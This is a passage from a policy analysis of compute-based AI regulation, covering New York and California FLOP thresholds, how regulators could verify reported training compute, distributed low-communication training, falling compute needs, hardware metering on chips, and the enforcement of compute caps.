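An earlier version of New York's law also had a cost test, which legislators removed in 2026. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), that version covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of compute to train. A model's legal status could therefore have depended on chip rents. At 40 per cent MFU, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours, which cost $119 million when rents were at their low in October 2025 and $192 million a year later. A developer with 55 per cent MFU would have paid $87 million in October 2025 and could have trained the same model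 without meeting the cost test.

The United States briefly had a national reporting rule based on hardware. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required reports on clusters that could exceed 10²⁰ operations a second and had networks faster than 100 gigabits a second, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A cluster needed about 101,000 H100s to reach that speed at the chip's dense 16-bit rate, but only about 25,000 at its 8-bit rate with sparsity. At 40 per cent MFU, the larger cluster could have completed a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days at the 16-bit rate.

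### Estimating FLOP from chips and days

An observer who knows how many chips a developer used, and for how long, still has to assume an MFU to estimate the training compute. The estimate is 3.6 times higher at the 40 per cent that xAI's rivals find hard to exceed than at xAI's reported 11 per cent. A 100-day run reaches 10²⁶ FLOP with about 29,000 H100s at the higher rate, but needs 106,000 at the lower one. For any cluster between those sizes, including the one with 30,000 H100s, an observer can't tell from the chip count whether the run passed the limit.

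The range is wider if the observer doesn't know which number format the developer used, how much of the training was reinforcement learning, or whether the cluster ran other jobs at the same time.

This uncertainty mainly affects developers some way behind the frontier. The largest training run in Epoch AI's 2025 estimates, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would exceed the American limits even if the estimate were four times too high. The uncertainty would also affect the leading developers if governments set a limit near the size of their current runs.

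The developer can avoid the problem by calculating compute from the model's architecture instead of the hardware. The EU accepts either method, and the European Commission (2025) covers both in an annex to its guidelines. For a dense model, the architecture-based method is a rule of thumb that uses the number of parameters and training tokens, so it requires no assumption about MFU. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models under the EU* points out that this method is harder to apply to complicated designs.

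Even a developer with perfect records needs to know which operations to count. Suppose training a model takes 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the chips repeat the whole forward pass to save memory, which raises the total to 1.07 × 10²⁶ FLOP. California and New York base their 10²⁶ thresholds on the operations "used" in training without specifying whether repeated ones count, so this model could be above or below the threshold.

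### Records that would narrow the range

A regulator can check a developer's compute figure against another company's records. If a cloud company's bills show that the developer used 30,000 H100s for 100 days, a claim of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP implies an MFU of 35 per cent, which is normal. A claim of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP implies 8 per cent, which could be accurate, since some runs are very inefficient, but would justify asking for the training logs.

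| Who holds the record | What it contains | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Parameters, tokens processed, training logs | Whether the records are complete and true |
| Cloud company | Chip types, chip-hours, network layout, power draw | MFU, and any chips the customer uses elsewhere |
| Electricity company | Power drawn by the site | What the chips were doing |
| The chip itself | Counts of operations and data transfers | Which model the operations were for |

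Cloud companies already collect their part of this data for billing and fraud detection, so Ansari rates it as ready to use. But Google, Meta and SpaceX train largely on their own chips, and no independent cloud company has a record of that training.

Software can also guess from power and network readings whether a job is AI training. Ansari cites classifiers that were right 95 per cent of the time across ten types of model, when nobody was trying to mislead them. That accuracy could still produce many false alarms. If 100 of a cloud's 10,000 large jobs are training runs, and the software misjudges 5 per cent of each kind, it correctly flags 95 training runs and wrongly flags 495 other jobs.

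Power readings on their own are less informative. Training BLOOM, a large open language model from 2022, drew about 150 kilowatts on average. Nobody would notice such a run from the electricity meter of a data centre that draws hundreds of megawatts. Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection gives false alarms.

The laws require little of this evidence. California makes developers publish facts about a new model such as its release date, languages and intended uses, but not its training compute. New York will require large developers to file a statement with their names, addresses, main owners and contacts, though the state office in charge can ask for more. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that legislators dropped a plan for independent audits starting in 2030 to address opposition to the bill. Ansari concludes that no government has an independent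 technical way to verify the compute that developers report.

California may improve its law's definitions. By January 2027, and every year after that, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to change them. It has to consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify that it does. Chip-hours would be easier to verify than FLOP, but a limit in chip-hours would count an hour on an H100 the same as an hour on a much faster chip unless officials converted them to a common unit.

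### Does scarcity make counting easier?

Belfield argues that the scarcity and cost of frontier hardware make oversight practical. Regulators can concentrate on five to ten large companies, because almost nobody else can afford the biggest training runs. He notes that many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers, compared with 6 to 59 for each controlled item in nuclear technology.

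High prices also give owners a reason to keep track of their chips. An H100 that earns $2.74 an hour brings in about $24,000 a year, so a company with thousands of them will normally know where they are and who is using them. A regulator can then ask for records that already exist. If chips were cheap and plentiful, more organisations would hold large numbers of them, and fewer would keep careful inventories.

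This argument is stronger for who owns chips than for who uses them. During the shortage, startups looked for chips at small, little-known providers, and some companies sublet capacity they had reserved years earlier. When a hyperscaler rents a neocloud's cluster and sublets it to an AI developer, one company owns the chips, another holds the main contract and a third knows what the chips are computing. A regulator may need records from all three to reconstruct one training run.

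Large clusters can also change users too quickly for most reporting schedules to capture. SpaceX leased Colossus 1 to Anthropic in May 2026, adding about a quarter to the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025. A list of owners would have shown no change, and an annual report of users could have been out of date for most of the year.

Better engineering can increase a company's training capacity without it buying or renting more chips. If xAI had raised its MFU from 11 to 40 per cent, its output would have grown as much as if it had bought 1.3 million more GPUs. This change would not appear in a chip registry, and the company's electricity use might rise only modestly. Chip counts are therefore useful for finding the few companies that could train a frontier model and for setting an upper limit on how much training they could have done, but they are a poor measure of how much a company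 did in a particular year.

### Pooling scattered idle chips

Compute governance would be much harder if developers could train frontier models on idle chips in hundreds of places. This is impractical with ordinary training because copies of the model exchange updates after each step. For a model with 100 billion parameters, sending one update at 16 bits per parameter takes at least 160 seconds over a 10-gigabit-per-second internet connection. If computing a step takes 10 seconds, the chips spend 94 per cent of their time waiting.

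In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication" training), a method that makes these exchanges rare. Each site starts with the same model, trains its own copy on different text for several hundred steps, and then calculates how far its parameters have moved since the last exchange. The sites average these changes, apply the average to the shared model with some momentum from earlier rounds, and start again from the result.

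With one exchange every 500 steps, the sites in the example would calculate for 5,000 seconds and then wait 160, so they would spend 3 per cent of the time waiting. Douillard and colleagues found that eight groups of chips working this way produced a model as good as one trained with an exchange at every step. Their models had at most 400 million parameters. Later versions of the method send the model in parts while training continues and compress the numbers, so they can use slower connections.

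Startups have since used such methods on larger models. Ansari reported in April 2026 that they had trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Prime Intellect trained one of these models, INTELLECT-1, on 1 trillion tokens in 2024, which by the rule of thumb took 6 × 10²² FLOP. The largest run in Epoch AI's 2025 estimates used about 8,000 times as much. A distributed run with 100 times the compute of INTELLECT-1 would use only a little over 1 per cent as much as that largest run.

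Memory, as well as slow connections, makes training across multiple sites difficult. With common training settings, a model with 100 billion parameters and the optimizer's running averages need about 1.6 terabytes of memory at every site. That is all the memory of 20 H100s, so two spare GPUs on a shared server are not enough. Sites with old chips also delay those with new ones unless the software lets them contribute less. Averaging over more sites, whose copies of the model have drifted further apart, also tends to make the model learn less from the same text.

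Many idle chips are also free only at night. If owners lent their chips for eight hours a night, a 100-day run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would need 438,000 H100s instead of 146,000. Someone would have to persuade many owners to lend chips that they keep in reserve in case they need them at short notice.

The method is more useful to a company with a few large sites, which can reserve its own chips and lay fast cables between the sites. This is the more realistic route to frontier training across several locations, and it involves large companies that regulators already watch. It still weakens any rule applied to one building at a time. The EU and the American states count all the compute used for a model, wherever the chips are, so splitting a run across sites does not change its legal status, but it gives officials more places to check.

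### Falling compute needs

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that governments were relying on an uncertain and fast-changing link between compute and risk. Small recent models often outperform much larger old ones because developers have better data and training methods. She recommended adjusting compute thresholds as the field changes and combining them with other measures of risk.

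DeepSeek's V3 supports her case. Its training used only about a third of the compute set as the EU's limit, yet Epoch AI places DeepSeek's models not far behind the leaders. The Commission can still classify such a model by decision, but it must then judge the model's capabilities, which the FLOP limit was meant to make unnecessary at the first stage.

A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated in two ways. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every year, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will take 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over three years, which is below the American thresholds. Developers also keep training larger models, so a fixed threshold covers more of them, including some that are no longer near the frontier.

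Proposals to update the limits address one problem or the other. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's limit to 10²⁶ FLOP, which would restrict its duties to the largest models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) suggests adjusting the limit whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than before, which would usually mean lowering it. A single limit can't serve both purposes for long, because raising it suits a law meant to monitor the leading developers, while lowering it suits one meant to keep a dangerous capability from spreading.

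Training compute does not include the compute a model uses for inference, when it produces answers. Many models give better answers if they first write out a long chain of reasoning. A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to write 1,000 tokens and 100 times as much to write 100,000. Two models with the same training compute can therefore have very different abilities in use.

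Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown gave the main reply to this kind of criticism in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). They argue that better algorithms let more developers reach a given capability, but also let the developers with the most compute go further. If efficiency doubles, a company with 10²⁵ FLOP can do what used to take 2 × 10²⁵, while one with 10²⁶ can do what used to take 2 × 10²⁶. The largest developers should therefore usually be the first to reach a new dangerous capability, and a government that watches them gets some warning before others reach it.

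The same applies to long reasoning. Serving a million 100,000-token answers a day would take about 4,700 H100s at 5 per cent MFU, so companies with more chips can offer more long reasoning. But someone who wants only a few dangerous answers needs very little hardware.

This reply is a persuasive case for watching the largest developers, but it doesn't show that a compute limit can contain a capability indefinitely. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, a larger company's better model does little to reduce the danger unless that company or a government has used the time before others caught up to prepare a defence. The reply also depends on the leaders using their compute reasonably well, and the ranking of developers in 2026 shows that some don't.

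Belfield gives a practical reason to keep using compute despite these weaknesses. Developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, but they know roughly how much compute a run will take before it starts. Regulators can therefore use a compute threshold to choose which models should be tested, then use the results to decide which further duties apply. Errors that would be unacceptable in a rule banning models can be tolerated when the threshold only selects models for testing.

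### Meters on chips

A chip that kept a trustworthy count of its own operations would remove most of the uncertainty about MFU. The H100 already has counters for arithmetic, memory access and traffic between GPUs, but engineers designed them to find faults, and Ansari thinks an owner who wanted to cheat could alter them too easily. They would be good enough for routine checks on a cooperative company.

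A more secure design puts thousands of small blocks on the chip, each with an allowance that runs down as the chip works. When the allowance is gone, the chip stops until it receives a new authorisation. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up fewer than 400 million of the H100's 80 billion. Another design places a separate processor between the chip and everything outside it, inside a case that destroys the secret keys if opened. Nobody has yet measured how much this would slow the chip.

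Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such features fully, and that enough of the new chips would reach data centres after another four years. If work began at the end of 2026, metering would therefore become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes what countries would need, besides the device itself, to trust one another's chips. Inspectors would watch the factories that make the security processor, and an international body would keep a register of chip factories, chips and data centres. Testers would take apart about one device in 1,000. If someone slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, this sampling alone would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one.

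The chips that companies already own are a harder problem because they have no such meter. Aarne and Petrie propose registering them and looking for hidden stockpiles. If a treaty stopped production, these unmetered chips would remain a large share of the world's stock for years. Owners also keep chips longer when chips are scarce. If the stock instead kept tripling every year, the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that companies had bought by the end of 2025 would be only a ninth of the total two years later.

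### Compute caps and idle reserves

A cap would ban training runs above a certain size, whereas current laws only attach duties to them. Al Ramiah and colleagues, one of whom works at the campaign group PauseAI, propose a worldwide "Compute Pause Button" that combines such a cap with chip registers, identity checks on buyers and limits on production. They would set the cap in FLOP because memory and network speed vary too much between systems to provide a clear threshold.

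The effect of idle capacity depends on what the cap limits. If governments had stopped all chip production at the end of 2025, when 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold were probably in service, using the idle chips would have raised capacity by 25 to 67 per cent. If developers had also doubled their average MFU from 20 to 40 per cent, total output would have grown by a factor of 2.5 to 3.3 without any new chips. The largest training runs have been growing four- to fivefold a year, so this increase would have equalled about seven to ten months of growth.

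The chips a developer already has in ordinary use are a much larger reserve. OpenAI probably has less than a quarter of its compute available for final training runs, so it could make a run at least four times as large by taking chips from experiments and users. It would lose customers, which limits how long it could do this, but a limit on chip production would not prevent it.

A cap on training runs leaves these chips in place. Companies would keep them powered, connected and in good repair because they could still use them to serve customers. One million H100-equivalents, about what Meta's laboratory used at the end of 2025, can perform 10²⁶ FLOP in three days at 40 per cent MFU, or in 11 days at 11 per cent, if they all work on one job. Quarterly reports would therefore come far too late to stop a large developer from breaking a cap, and inspectors would need readings at least every day.

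For the same reason, training could restart almost immediately if a pause ended or a treaty collapsed. That million H100-equivalents could repeat the largest run of 2025 in about two weeks. Hardware stored without power would take longer to bring into use, because each site would still have to wait for its electricity connection. Keeping the chips idle during a pause would make violations easier to detect, since inspectors could check that the power was off, but it would cut off everyone who uses existing models.

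A lower cap is also harder to enforce. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days takes about 200 megawatts, which is difficult to hide. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP over the same period takes about 2,900 H100s and 4 megawatts, no more power than many ordinary data centres use. If better algorithms forced governments to lower the cap over time, they would need to monitor many more sites, including idle clusters that are too small to exceed a cap near the frontier but large enough to exceed a lower one.
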